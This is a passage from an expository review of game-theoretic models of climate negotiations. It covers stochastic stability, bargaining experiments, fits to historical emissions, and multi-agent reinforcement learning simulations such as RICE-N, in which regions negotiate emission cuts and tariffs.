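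When players occasionally err by one unit, their shares tend towards the core division that maximizes the product of their payoffs, with more weight for players that take larger samples of the record. These players get more weight because doubling a player's sample doubles the number of errors needed to make it concede.

This result holds only for some of the players. In Agastya's example with four players, the first two can together produce 100 without the others, and all four can produce 101. The first two end up with 50 each, but every way of dividing the remaining unit between the other two is stochastically stable. The errors that end a convention soonest make one of the first two players concede, so the division between the other two doesn't affect how long the convention lasts.

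The long-run outcome can also differ from what competition would produce. In another of his examples, a buyer needs only one of two sellers, and either pairing produces 300. Competition would give the buyer nearly all of the 300, but in the stochastically stable outcome each seller demands 100, only one makes the sale, and the buyer gets 200.

In these models, players who fail to agree get nothing, whatever they demand, so breakdown is never a strict equilibrium and error counts are needed only to compare one agreement with another. In Smead and colleagues' model, they are also needed to compare agreement with breakdown, and by hand calculation breakdown is usually more stable. Suppose equal countries take turns replying to the latest demands, the target is half of normal emissions, δ = 0.1, and all errors are equally likely. A single mistaken demand can end any agreement. To end a breakdown,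 one country out of three must mistakenly offer deep cuts. With eight countries, four must do so at once, and with 20, eleven must.

### Why the kind of error matters

Young assumes that a party is as likely to ask for too little by mistake as for too much. In *Evolutionary Bargaining with Intentional Idiosyncratic Play*, Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2009) consider this unrealistic because workers who depart from an established wage are usually trying to get more, and employers are usually trying to pay less. Naidu and his co-authors call such departures intentional and ask which convention lasts if no other kind occurs.

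They use a contract game, in which two sides, Row and Column, must name the same contract or both get nothing. It is the coordination game with conflicting preferences described earlier, but with more than two options. Their example has three contracts, with Row's payoff listed first: (5, 60), (12, 20) and (36, 1). Row and Column each stand for a large population, and members of one meet members of the other at random.

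Mistakes by either side can move the population from the (5, 60) convention to (12, 20). If a share p of Row players demand the new contract by mistake, Column players will follow once 20p is at least 60(1 − p), which requires 75 per cent of Row players. If a share p of Column players offer it by mistake, Row players will follow once 12p is at least 5(1 − p), which requires only 29.4 per cent of Column players. The same calculation gives the percentage that must err for every other move between conventions.

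| Move | Row players who must err | Column players who must err | Side that gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 60) to (12, 20) | 75.0 | 29.4 | Row |
| (5, 60) to (36, 1) | 98.4 | 12.2 | Row |
| (12, 20) to (5, 60) | 25.0 | 70.6 | Column |
| (12, 20) to (36, 1) | 95.2 | 25.0 | Row |
| (36, 1) to (5, 60) | 1.6 | 87.8 | Column |
| (36, 1) to (12, 20) | 4.8 | 75.0 | Column |

In every row, the move takes fewer errors when they come from the side that would lose by it, because the other side gains by following. So if all errors are equally likely, conventions change mainly when people make mistakes against their own interest. For example, one such move requires 12.2 per cent of Column players to give up a contract worth 60 to them and offer one worth 1.

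To compare three conventions, we find the set of moves that leads to each one from the other two with the fewest total errors. The convention with the lowest total is stochastically stable. For example, if any agent can err, the set for (12, 20) consists of a move from (5, 60) to (36, 1), which takes 12.2 errors, and a move from (36, 1) to (12, 20), which takes 4.8, for a total of 17.0.

| Destination | Total if anyone may err | Total if only the side that gains may err |
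|---|---|---|
| (5, 60) | 26.6 | 145.6 |
| (12, 20) | 17.0 | 150.0 |
| (36, 1) | 37.2 | 169.0 |

With unintended errors, the contract that lasts is (12, 20), the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its best possible payoff (a third of 36 and a third of 60). With intentional errors, it is (5, 60), the Nash bargaining solution, which has the largest product of payoffs (300, compared with 240 and 36 for the other two). The same people playing the same game would end up with very different contracts, depending only on the direction of their rare mistakes. The second result is narrow, because the totals for the first two contracts differ by only 3 per cent.

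In the Nash demand game, both kinds of error lead to the Nash solution when the populations are equal in size. A player who asks for too little in this game still gets what it asked for, so the other side has much less to gain by following the mistake. Binmore, Samuelson and Young had already worked out this contrast between the two games for unintended errors. Naidu and colleagues built on their method and also found that the smaller population does better in the intentional model, because a small group is more likely to have an unusually high proportion of errors by chance.

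Hwang, Lim and colleagues, in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, also asked whether people less often make errors that would lower their payoff more. The answers to this question and the previous one together determine which division lasts in a contract game.

| | Errors in any direction | Only errors that ask for more |
|---|---|---|
| All errors equally likely | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | Nash solution |
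| Costly errors rarer | Logit solution | Egalitarian solution |

The egalitarian solution gives both sides the same payoff. When many contracts are available, each only slightly different from the next, about half of a population must err to end any convention by asking for a little more. The conventions differ in how much those people risk. Someone who demands a different contract and fails loses their current payoff, so the poorer side has the least to lose and errs most often. The convention that lasts is therefore the one in which the poorer side is as well off as possible. None of the three contracts above is an equal split, but by a rough count the most likely to last is (12, 20), where the poorer side gets 12 instead of 5 or 1.

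The logit solution is new. Oddly, it can give one side less when that side's best possible payoff rises. The prospect of a better contract makes that side more likely to leave its current one, so the conventions that favour that side become less stable.

### What errors people make

Hwang and colleagues ran an experiment with 100 participants in Hong Kong to test which kind of error people make. In each of five sessions, two groups of ten played 200 rounds of a contract game with five options. The participants knew their own payoffs and what the other group had chosen in the previous round. They didn't know the other group's payoffs, so they couldn't apply ideas of fairness they already held.

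More than 90 per cent of choices were best replies. Of the 1,012 that were not, 844 (83 per cent) asked for more than the best reply would have given, so they could have been intentional. That share somewhat overstates the evidence for intentional errors. Someone whose best reply is a modest contract has more ways to ask for more than to ask for less, so even random errors would often look intentional. The researchers therefore tested six combinations of group and best reply, and in four of them intentional-looking errors were significantly more common than expected by chance. Participants also departed from their best reply more often when that reply paid them less.

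Both findings favour the egalitarian solution as the long-run outcome. But only one of the five sessions ended there, while three ended at the Nash solution and one at the convention that matches both the Kalai–Smorodinsky and the logit solution. Hwang and his co-authors do not count this against the theory, because 200 rounds are too few to show which convention would last. For the same reason, the sessions do not confirm the theory either. They show which errors people make, and the long-run outcome is inferred from those errors using the theory.

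In three pilot sessions where participants could see the other side's payoffs, all the groups reached the egalitarian convention within a few rounds. The participants probably recognized an equal split and expected others to do the same, since rare errors could hardly have produced the convention so quickly.

### How long the prediction takes to come true

The main objection to stochastic stability is that the predicted outcome may take far too long to appear. The next table uses the earlier example of a standard that pays 4 against a safe 3, with agents who meet in random pairs and err 5 per cent of the time. It gives the average wait, calculated by hand, before enough agents err in the same round to push the group past its tipping point.

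| Number of agents | Wait to leave the new standard | Wait to leave the old format |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 87 rounds | About 600 million rounds |
| 100 | About 370 billion rounds | About 3 × 10⁷⁶ rounds |

A group of 100 that started with the new standard would keep it for any period that matters, although the theory predicts the old format. The starting point therefore predicts what such a group will use much better than the count of errors does. With ten agents, the theory's prediction could come true, but 87 rounds would take most of a century if each round were an annual climate conference.

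More frequent errors shorten the wait but make the prediction less accurate, since it is exact only when errors are extremely rare. Zhang and her co-authors acknowledge that they have no results on how fast their algorithm converges. Their agents reached the predicted outcomes within 10,000 steps, but there were only two agents.

Glenn Ellison replied to this objection in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (1993) by showing that the wait can be short, even in a very large population, if agents interact only with their neighbours. Suppose the 100 agents stand in a ring and each deals only with the two next to it. An agent with one neighbour on each format expects 2 from the new and 3 from the old, so it chooses the old. If two adjacent agents revert to the old format by mistake, each then has a reason to keep it, and the agents on either side of them switch in the next round.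 The old format then spreads by one agent in each direction per round. With a 5 per cent error rate, two neighbours will err together within about five rounds on average, and the old format will cover the ring in at most about 50 more rounds, apart from occasional new errors.

Local interaction speeds up change only towards the risk-dominant equilibrium. If a new standard is better but riskier than the old one, two neighbours in a ring who adopt it soon switch back, because each still has one neighbour using the old standard. Local interaction therefore brings the worse outcome sooner in this case.

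How far Ellison's reply applies depends on who affects whom. A country's emissions affect every other country, so treaty talks are closer to the fully mixed group, where an agreement or a breakdown can last longer than any realistic negotiation. Software agents that exchange messages with a few regular partners are closer to the ring.

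## Tests with people and with the emissions record

The countries in Smead and colleagues' simulation start with random demands and revise them by a fixed formula, which people are unlikely to do. To see how people bargain, Gosnell and Tavoni had 336 volunteers at the London School of Economics play a version of the same game in 56 groups of six. Each volunteer represented a country, and if the group reached a deal, the volunteer earned money in proportion to the emissions that country kept.

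### Bargaining under a shrinking limit

Each group began with £100, which stood for its current emissions. In every round, each of the six players named the percentage of their share they wanted to keep. If the total was at or below the target, the talks ended and all players received what they had demanded. Otherwise they tried again. The target was 60 per cent of current emissions in the first two rounds, and it fell by ten points every two rounds until it reached 30 per cent. Players therefore had one chance to learn from a failure before delay cost them money. If a group had no deal after eight rounds, each player got 10 per cent of their starting money.

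In 11 groups, all the players had equal shares. In the other 45, two rich players had £30 each and four poor players had £10 each. In 31 of these unequal groups, the rich players, the poor players or both made a side deal before each new target took effect. Each player in a deal proposed a maximum demand for players of their type, and the average of the proposals became a binding limit on them all for the next two rounds.

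| Version | Groups | Deal by round 2 | Deal by round 4 | Deal by round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 11 | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Unequal shares, no side deal | 14 | 64% | 79% | 86% |
| Side deal among the poor | 10 | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Side deal among the rich | 10 | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| Side deals among both | 11 | 55% | 73% | 100% |

Of the 56 groups, 53 reached a deal. Side deals made little difference. Among the unequal groups, 61 per cent of those with side deals agreed in the first two rounds, compared with 64 per cent of those without. By the last round the figures were 97 and 86 per cent, but that gap reflects only three failures, one among the 31 groups with side deals and two among the 14 without.

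The results resemble the simulation in one respect. In the simulation, early cuts by the small countries helped more than cuts by the large ones. Similarly, groups with a side deal among the poor had the highest early success rate, at 80 per cent, and those with a side deal among the rich had the lowest, at 50 per cent. But this is a difference of only three groups, which is too few to confirm the pattern.

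The experiment also tested something slightly different from the simulation. Smead and colleagues' program imposed an early cut of a fixed size, whereas the volunteers chose their own limits. When only the poor made a side deal, their most common proposal for the first two rounds was 100 per cent, which is no limit. The results are therefore better evidence of what happens when a subset of countries has the chance to commit than of what a real commitment would achieve.

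When the rich players made side deals, they limited their demands to 62 per cent on average in groups that agreed in the first two rounds, and to 73 per cent in the others. Gosnell and Tavoni conclude that commitments by large emitters are of the greatest importance. That may be right, but nobody assigned the limits at random, and rich players who accepted a low limit would probably have made modest demands without one. The rich players' larger share of the money also helps explain the result. The two of them held 60 per cent, so if both lowered their demands by ten points, the group's total fell by six points, while the same concession from all four poor players lowered it by four.

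The experiment and the simulation gave opposite results on inequality. In the simulation, unequal countries agreed more often than equal ones. In the laboratory, all the equal groups had a deal by round four, but a fifth of the unequal groups without side deals did not. This is weak evidence against the model, because a difference of that size could fairly easily arise by chance, and the two kinds of group did equally well in the first two rounds.

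### How people adjusted their demands

The 95 per cent success rate in the experiment is much higher than the 20 per cent that eight equal countries managed in the simulation, and much of the difference comes from the rules. In the experiment, the first total at or below the target ended the talks, even if it was far below, whereas countries in the simulation kept revising until they settled close to the target. Under the laboratory rules, the eight countries that opened at 0.55 in the earlier example would have had a deal as soon as they dropped to 0.15.

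The constant payoff for failure also mattered, because it removed what keeps simulated countries at business as usual. Gosnell and Tavoni call the disagreement equilibria in this game strict in their paper's supplement, but they can't be strict if a player can change a demand in failed talks without losing anything.

The volunteers' opening demands also helped. In unequal groups, the rich opened by demanding 60 per cent on average and the poor 67 per cent. Weighted by size, the average was about 63 per cent, just above the target of 60. Smead and colleagues had recommended bringing opening demands closer to the target, and these volunteers did so unprompted, presumably because the target was an obvious place to start.

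The players also did not overcorrect much. Players in unequal groups that agreed in the first two rounds kept about £56 of the £60 available (calculated by hand). By contrast, six equal countries that first demanded 63 per cent and followed Smead's learning rule would all have demanded 45 per cent in the second round and reached a deal that wasted a quarter of what they could have kept.

Gosnell and Tavoni found that players demanded more after players of the other type conceded. Poor players raised their demands by almost four points for each rich player who had demanded no more than the target in the previous round, and rich players raised theirs by almost three points for each such poor player. The learning agents also demand more after others concede. But an agent in Smead's model reacts only to the total it expects from the others, while the volunteers responded this way only to concessions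 by the other type.

The players also looked ahead, demanding almost six points less in the second round at each target, just before the target tightened. The simulated countries face no deadline and would not react to one.

As in the simulation, large emitters made the deeper cuts, but for a different reason. In the laboratory, the difference was present from the first round and was partly due to fairness. Rich players who named fairness as their main motive opened at 52 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for other rich players. Poor players who named fairness asked for slightly more than other poor players.

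Concern for fairness can also make people harder to satisfy. After the game, Gosnell and Tavoni asked players to imagine that their demand would decide whether a deal was reached in the last round, when the target was 30 per cent. On average, the least they would accept was 30 per cent, although failure would leave them with only 10. A simulated country in that position keeps lowering its demand until it would gain almost nothing from a deal. People who insist on a fair share can do little to offset someone else's larger demand, so the volunteers may have done well mainly because few groups reached the last round.

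### Paying to avoid a collective loss

In most climate experiments, players contribute to a common fund instead of dividing a limit. The best known is *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008). Six players each received €40 and could contribute €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds, without communicating. They kept their remaining money if the group's contributions reached €120, and otherwise lost it with a known probability. The success rates below come from a review, *Cooperation studies of catastrophe avoidance* (Hurlstone, Wang and colleagues, 2016). The two middle columns are hand calculations.

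| Risk of loss after failure | Kept if all give €20 | Expected if nobody gives | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0% |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 10% |
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 50% |

The review describes the game as having a safe equilibrium, in which everyone gives €20, and a dangerous one, in which nobody gives anything, but players clearly face that choice only when the risk is 90 per cent. Half the groups still failed at that level. At 50 per cent, a player who expects the other five to pay their share is indifferent between giving €20 and giving nothing. At 10 per cent, the same player does better by giving nothing, so the safe outcome is not an equilibrium. The failures at lower risk may therefore have been sensible decisions.

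According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, most groups missed the target by a small margin. This is about the worst result possible, since the players gave up a good deal of money and then risked losing the rest. Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on the experiment, told the news agency IPS that groups that failed could learn to do better if they played again. That is plausible, but the experiment couldn't test it because each group played only once, and all ten rounds counted towards a single target.

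Players could learn how much the others were giving, and this affected whether groups succeeded. Tavoni and colleagues ran a version with a 50 per cent risk in which a computer made the players' contributions for the first three rounds. Half the groups succeeded when it took €2 a round from everyone, but only 20 per cent did when it took €4 from three players and nothing from the other three, because the players it had taken nothing from kept contributing less. Non-binding pledges raised these success rates to 70 and 60 per cent respectively.

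Half the groups therefore succeeded after an evenly shared start, compared with a tenth in Milinski's experiment at the same risk. The early contributions gave players a reason to trust each other, but they also made giving up less attractive. Once a player has paid €6, completing the fair share still leaves €20, while stopping now leaves an expected €17 if the group fails.

### When nobody knows where the danger lies

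Real negotiators do not know exactly how much warming would be catastrophic. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would succeed while this uncertainty is small and fail once it exceeds a certain level. They tested the prediction with groups of ten players who bought chips to avert a disaster.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a game played in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and up to ten expensive ones at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost €15. The players made non-binding proposals for a group target and non-binding pledges of contributions, then bought their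 chips in a single round. The group could buy only 100 cheap chips, so any higher total required expensive ones.

The dividing line follows from what one more chip is worth to its buyer. If the number of chips needed is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of width W, another chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by 1/W, so it is worth 15/W + 0.05 euros. An expensive chip is worth its price only if W is below about 16.

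| Chips needed | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 for the last one | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

In the last three rows, trust could not have made an agreement stable, because each player would have gained by buying fewer expensive chips. Uncertainty had turned a coordination game back into a Prisoner's Dilemma. Only the failures in the first two rows are problems of equilibrium selection, because a good equilibrium existed there and some groups did not reach it. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be matters much less. The same two researchers found in an earlier experiment, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), that cooperation survived it.

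With a single round of buying, players could react to pledges but not to what others had done. Hurlstone, White and Newell therefore returned to the ten-round game, with 240 people in 40 groups. Each player had $40, and players made non-binding proposals and pledges before rounds 1 and 6. A group that missed the target lost 90 per cent of its remaining money. Ten groups knew the target was $120. Another ten knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. The other 20 groups began with that same range and unexpectedly received a narrower one before round 6.

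| Information about the target | Average group contribution | Groups that gave at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 | $109 | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 | $124 | 70% |

Contributions stayed fairly steady when players knew the target but declined over the rounds when they did not, especially in the second half. The narrower of the two warnings made contributions jump in round 6, after which they gradually declined. It raised contributions significantly, but with ten groups in each version, the rise in the success rate from 30 to 70 per cent could be due to chance. Only a fifth of the groups that received it gave the $132 that would have made them completely safe, although that was just $22 per player.

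For one of these versions, the researchers used a one-shot analysis, treating the ten rounds as a single decision, and calculated that groups facing the widest range would give about $11 in equilibrium. The groups gave nine times as much. Their contributions fell over the rounds, as one would expect if players were slowly learning to free ride, but were still far from the equilibrium after ten rounds. In a negotiation that lasts only a few rounds, the starting point can matter more than where learning would eventually lead.

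### The Paris Agreement as a test

Smead and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the United Nations talks were unlikely to succeed without dramatic changes, and they recommended side agreements. In November of that year, the United States and China jointly announced emissions goals, and in December 2015 countries adopted the Paris Agreement. The side agreement seems to have helped the talks succeed, despite the forecast.

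In the model, however, an agreement needs demands that fit within the common target, and the pledges that countries made for Paris did not fit within theirs. The agreement's goal is to keep warming well below 2°C, but the pledges would have limited it to about 2.7°C, according to Climate Action Tracker figures in the 2016 review by Hurlstone and colleagues. The United Nations Environment Programme's Emissions Gap Report for 2024 projected about 3.1°C under the policies then in force. The first figure assumes that countries keep their promises and the second is based on what they are doing, so the difference does not show that the outlook worsened. There was a similar gap in the laboratory groups, where players who did not know the threshold pledged less than they had proposed and then contributed less than they had pledged.

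In the model, countries comply because any country that exceeds its share ruins the deal for everyone, including itself. The Paris Agreement also lacks this incentive. The United States left the agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave again. The other members did not return to business as usual after the first departure, so their pledges evidently did not depend on the total meeting the target.

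The Paris Agreement also differs from the disagreement equilibrium, in which no country cuts emissions. The model has no intermediate outcome because its payoff drops all at once at the target. If damage instead rises gradually, a treaty that falls short of its target still prevents some damage.

The forecast was therefore right in the model's own terms, but it was easy to get right, since a Prisoner's Dilemma also predicts cuts that are too small. Barrett's treaty theory arguably fits better, because it explains why nearly every country would join a treaty that requires little of its members. We cannot tell from the Paris Agreement whether countries missed an agreement they would have kept or whether no such agreement existed.

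The side agreement between the United States and China is just as hard to judge, because nobody knows what other countries would have pledged without it. Its goals became part of the two countries' pledges for Paris, and many observers thought that the announcement had encouraged others. Gosnell and Tavoni expected that the agreement would not lead low emitters to promise more, based on how poor players in their experiment reacted to concessions by the rich. They also warned that a real side deal is easier to abandon than one in the laboratory, where the software enforced it.

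### Fitting games to 173 years of emissions

A more direct approach is to ask which game would have produced the world's actual emissions. Banihashemi, Storm and Barfuss tried this in *The Strategic Dynamics of the Anthropocene*, a June 2026 preprint, using annual carbon dioxide emissions from 1850 to 2022. They represented the world as two blocs that learn whether to cooperate or pollute.

Two numbers define the game. Greed, g, is what a bloc gains by polluting when the other cooperates. Fear, f, is what it loses by cooperating when the other pollutes. If both are positive, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If only greed is positive, it is Chicken, and if only fear is positive, it is a stag hunt. If neither is positive, cooperation is always better, and the game is called Harmony. A fifth version is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which fear and greed are equal. The researchers fitted each version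 once with identical blocs and once with different ones, for a total of ten fits.

The blocs learn by a version of the replicator rule. If p is the probability that a bloc pollutes, its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), change every year by

α(g × C + f × D),

where α is the bloc's learning rate, C is the probability that the other bloc cooperates and D is the probability that it pollutes. World emissions are the sum of the two blocs' probabilities of polluting, multiplied by a constant, plus random noise. The researchers then used Bayesian methods to find the values of all these numbers that best explain the record. The scores below measure how well each version predicts years left out of the fit, and higher is better.

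| Game | Identical blocs | Different blocs |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 151.6 | 158.5 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, fear equal to greed | 150.7 | 155.9 |
| Chicken | 151.7 | No single solution |
| Stag hunt | −45.4 | 76.6 |
| Harmony | −268.2 | −268.5 |

In the best-scoring version, one bloc produces 79 per cent of emissions and is driven mainly by greed, while the other is driven mainly by fear. Banihashemi and colleagues conclude that climate change is more likely to be a free-riding problem than a coordination failure. They expect emissions to keep rising, leading to roughly 2.8°C of warming by 2100.

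The stag hunt fails because the model can represent the very low emissions of 1850 only as almost complete cooperation, which is stable in a stag hunt. In the best version, the blocs start with a 0.2 and a 1.6 per cent chance of polluting. When C is close to 1 and g is negative, the formula makes pollution rarer every year, so emissions can't take off. With identical blocs, the fitted stag hunt avoids this only because greed is practically zero. The failure has little to do with climate talks, since emissions were low in 1850 because there was little industry, not because countries were holding back for one another's sake.

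The success of the Prisoner's Dilemma has a similar explanation. When fear equals greed, C and D add up to 1 and the log-odds rise by the same amount every year. If the blocs are identical, the result is an ordinary S-shaped growth curve, which scores almost as well as the best version. The spread of coal, oil and gas could produce the same curve without any strategic behaviour. Banihashemi and colleagues keep the link between polluting and emissions constant, because a changing link might account for the variation they want to explain by learning. They acknowledge that this choice leaves out major economic and technological changes.

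Because it has only two blocs, the model also cannot show coalitions forming or China becoming a major emitter, and it cannot include the effect of group size that drives Smead's results. The researchers compare the larger bloc to the industrialized countries, which produced about 74 per cent of cumulative fossil emissions, but they caution that the match does not validate this comparison, since they fitted the model only to world totals. Most of the record also predates international climate negotiations, with 142 of its 173 years falling before the United Nations climate convention of 1992. Because the model holds payoffs constant, its fit cannot show whether the Paris Agreement changed them, although the paper says the agreement failed to do so.

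Even taken at face value, the scores do not rule out a problem of equilibrium selection. Chicken, in which the parties still have to settle which of them will give way, scores as well as the Prisoner's Dilemma when the blocs are identical. When the blocs differ, the procedure finds two solutions for Chicken, one of which closely resembles the best Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers did not test a bargaining game with a common target, such as Smead's.

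If Banihashemi and colleagues are right that countries face a Prisoner's Dilemma, better opening offers and more cautious learning would not help much, because countries would abandon any resulting agreement. They recommend first making free riding less profitable, through cheaper clean energy and trade penalties, and then supporting vulnerable countries so that they have less to fear from cooperating. They expect the first step to turn the game into a stag hunt. Changing the larger bloc's fear by 20 per cent alters emissions over the rest of the century by only 1 per cent in their Prisoner's Dilemma, but by 22 per cent in their stag hunt, where the smaller bloc's starting behaviour matters even more.

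## Reinforcement learners in simulated climate negotiations

Banihashemi and colleagues recommended trade penalties as one way to make free riding less profitable, but a fit to past emissions cannot show how countries would respond to such penalties. Other researchers have built simulations in which regions negotiate, set tariffs and learn by trial and error. They can change the rules of the talks, retrain the regions and compare the results.

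These simulations use multi-agent reinforcement learning. The agents have no built-in rule for forecasting each other's behavior, such as the averaging in Smead and colleagues' model. Each agent tries actions, observes the rewards, and gradually comes to favor the actions that earned higher rewards.

### How a negotiation becomes a training environment

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira, 2026) describes a simple version with four identical countries. It runs for 70 policy years, from 2016 to 2085, and each year has three stages.

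1. **Proposal.** Each agent sends every other agent an offer, which states the effort it promises and the effort it wants in return. Each can be 0, 0.5 or 1.
2. **Evaluation.** Each agent accepts or rejects the offers it has received. If several accepted deals apply to the same agent, only the most demanding one counts.
3. **Climate.** Each agent sets its effort at 0, 0.5 or 1 on clean energy, methane and land use. It also invests 0, 3 or 8 per cent of its output in protection against climate damage. The deals cover only methane.

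A climate model turns the group's emissions into a temperature, and each agent receives its reward for the year. The reward is minus the sum of the agent's climate damage and its costs, so all rewards are negative and those closer to zero are better. Damage rises with the fourth power of warming, and the cost of cutting emissions rises with the square of effort. All agents face the same warming, but each pays only for its own cuts.

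A neural network, called the agent's policy, takes in the temperature, the year, everyone's emissions and the current deals, and gives each possible action a probability. Policy-gradient learning improves the policy in small steps:

1. The agents play through all 70 years, choosing actions at random according to their current probabilities.
2. For each action, the algorithm adds up the rewards that the agent received from then on. It compares the sum with a forecast from a second network, the critic.
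3. If the result beat the forecast, the algorithm makes that action slightly more likely in similar situations. If it fell short, the action becomes slightly less likely.
4. The agents play again with their new policies.

The algorithm in this study, proximal policy optimization, also limits how far one update can move a policy.

The smallest case shows how such learners select among equilibria. Suppose an agent has two options and chooses the first with probability p. On average, each update changes the log-odds of the first option by

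α × p(1 − p) × (R₁ − R₂),

where α is the learning rate and R₁ and R₂ are the average rewards of the two options against the others' current policies. This has the same sign as the change under the replicator equation, so a single learner moves in the same direction as a population that copies success. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, polluting always pays more, and two such learners end up polluting.

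In the earlier choice between a new standard and a safe old format, both learners drift towards the old format because of how they start. Untrained networks usually choose nearly at random, and the old format, which is the risk-dominant action, is the better reply to a partner who does so. Learners drift towards the risk-dominant action for the same reason in any symmetric game with two players and two strict equilibria.

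Policy-gradient learners adjust in small steps, which should at least prevent the overcorrection in Smead and colleagues' model, where every country jumps to its best reply. But each learner treats the other agents as part of its environment, which keeps changing because they are learning too.

### RICE-N and its two protocols

*AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2025) presents a more detailed environment called RICE-N, which adds negotiation and learning to the RICE model. Chen and Shi also used RICE, and the regions in their work abandoned a cooperative plan when each chose its best reply to the others. Dai (2023), in *Explore the possibility of advancing climate negotiations on the basis of regional trade organizations*, reports that an earlier version of RICE-N, built for a competition, had 27 regions.

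Rawat (2026) describes the 2025 version in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. In each five-year step, a region chooses how much to save, how far to cut emissions, what to import and what tariffs to charge, and its reward depends on consumption per person. All regions share one network but give it different inputs. Before each round of economic activity, the regions negotiate under one of two protocols.

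Under Bilateral Negotiation, each region offers every other region one mitigation rate that it promises and another that it requests. Each region must then meet the highest rate set for it in any accepted deal. Under Basic Club, regions propose mitigation rates for a club, and those that accept a rate become members with a common minimum. Outsiders that mitigate less face a tariff. The economist William Nordhaus had proposed climate clubs of this kind as a remedy for free riding.

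Zhang, Williams and colleagues found that both protocols significantly reduced warming compared with no negotiation, while production fell slightly. The regions also shared the costs of cutting emissions more evenly. However, the club puts tariffs on outsiders, which the one-shot coalition model did not include. These tariffs change the payoffs, so although the result looks much better than that model's treaty of four among 20 countries, it does not show that learning overcomes the free riding the model predicts.

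Wozny, Renting and colleagues (2023, *AI4GCC*) designed Basic Club for the competition version. They also tried a variant in which a region could join a club and then choose not to mitigate at the club's level.

| Rules, 2023 version | Warming over 100 years |
|---|---|
| No negotiation | 4.43°C |
| Basic Club, members may defect | 3.20°C |
| Basic Club, members cannot defect | 2.09°C |

### Promises that the software enforces

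In the ordinary Basic Club, a region that has accepted a mitigation rate cannot go below it. The software enforces this through action masking, which removes the lower rates from the region's options for the next five years. The regions learn which rates to propose and accept, but they have no chance to learn to keep a promise. RICE-N resembles the one-shot coalition model in this respect, since countries in that model can stay out but members always do what the treaty requires.

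The software also enforces the tariffs. In the 2023 rules, a club at mitigation level 9 must charge a region at level 7 a tariff of at least 3, and a club at level 6 may charge a region at level 8 at most 2. In both examples, the limit is 10 minus the exporter's level. Enforcement therefore prevents the free-rider problem that Okada saw in trade sanctions, where members leave the punishing to others.

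The variant with defection gives a rough measure of how much enforcement mattered. With binding promises, the club reduced warming by 2.34°C compared with no negotiation. When members could defect, the reduction was 1.23°C, so nearly half of the benefit depended on the promises being binding. The rest might have come from regions learning to comply, since tariffs give them a reason to mitigate. However, Wozny and colleagues report that RICE-N's sanctions did not affect rewards as expected, so it is hard to say why the regions mitigated as much as they did.

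The rule that only the highest accepted rate counts also favours cooperation before training. Suppose 27 untrained regions each propose one of ten levels at random and accept each of the other 26 proposals with probability one half. By hand calculation, 74 per cent of them would have to mitigate at the top level and 94 per cent at one of the top two. To free ride, a region must learn to reject almost every ambitious proposal. Rejecting one usually makes little difference, because the region has accepted another that is nearly as demanding, so it learns little from the reward. Low warming after training could therefore reflect slow learning rather than a stable club.

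*AI4GCC*, a companion critique by Renting, Wozny and colleagues (2023), lists action masking and actions with no relevant effect among the main problems with RICE-N. It also calls the damage estimates in this family of models too optimistic and the costs of cutting emissions unrealistic.

Rawat describes the 2025 club as self-sustaining in the configurations that Zhang, Williams and colleagues tested. In his account, regions commit to the rates they accept, so this is best read as a claim about membership. That regions kept joining is meaningful because they could have rejected every proposal, but it does not show whether they would have complied if they had been free not to.

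JUSTICE, another model that Rawat covers, avoids both questions by giving all its regions one shared reward, based on global temperature and global output, so no region gains privately from free riding. The model can show which combinations of warming and output are possible, but not whether self-interested regions would reach them.

### Agents that are free to break their promises

Moll-Elsborg and her co-authors let agents accept a commitment and then ignore it. They added negotiation to an environment from *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Lassen, Agriesti and colleagues (2026). That earlier work mainly aimed for speed. Its climate model, CICERO-SCM, tracks 40 greenhouse gases and takes about 0.4 seconds per simulated year, so a 70-year game would take about half a minute and 100,000 practice games more than a month.

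Lassen and colleagues trained a neural network on 20,000 emission pathways to imitate the climate model. The network ran about 1,000 times as fast as the model, with a typical error of 0.0004°C, and made the agents' training more than 100 times as fast. They used it with four identical agents that could only switch to cleaner energy, and with ten agents that differed from one another and had several ways to act. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues report that, without negotiation, the agents in this environment did less to limit warming than a simple coordinated plan would have.

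In the version with negotiation, the agents first made deals they could break without penalty. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues compared the results with an equal-effort benchmark, in which all four agents take the same fixed actions every year. They trained the agents three times at each level of climate damage.

| Climate damage | Collective reward, learned | Collective reward, equal effort | Peak warming, learned | Peak warming, equal effort |
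|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −50.15 to −50.12 | −49.60 | 1.566–1.570°C | 1.512°C |
| Medium | −89.50 to −88.15 | −87.12 | 1.539–1.560°C | 1.512°C |
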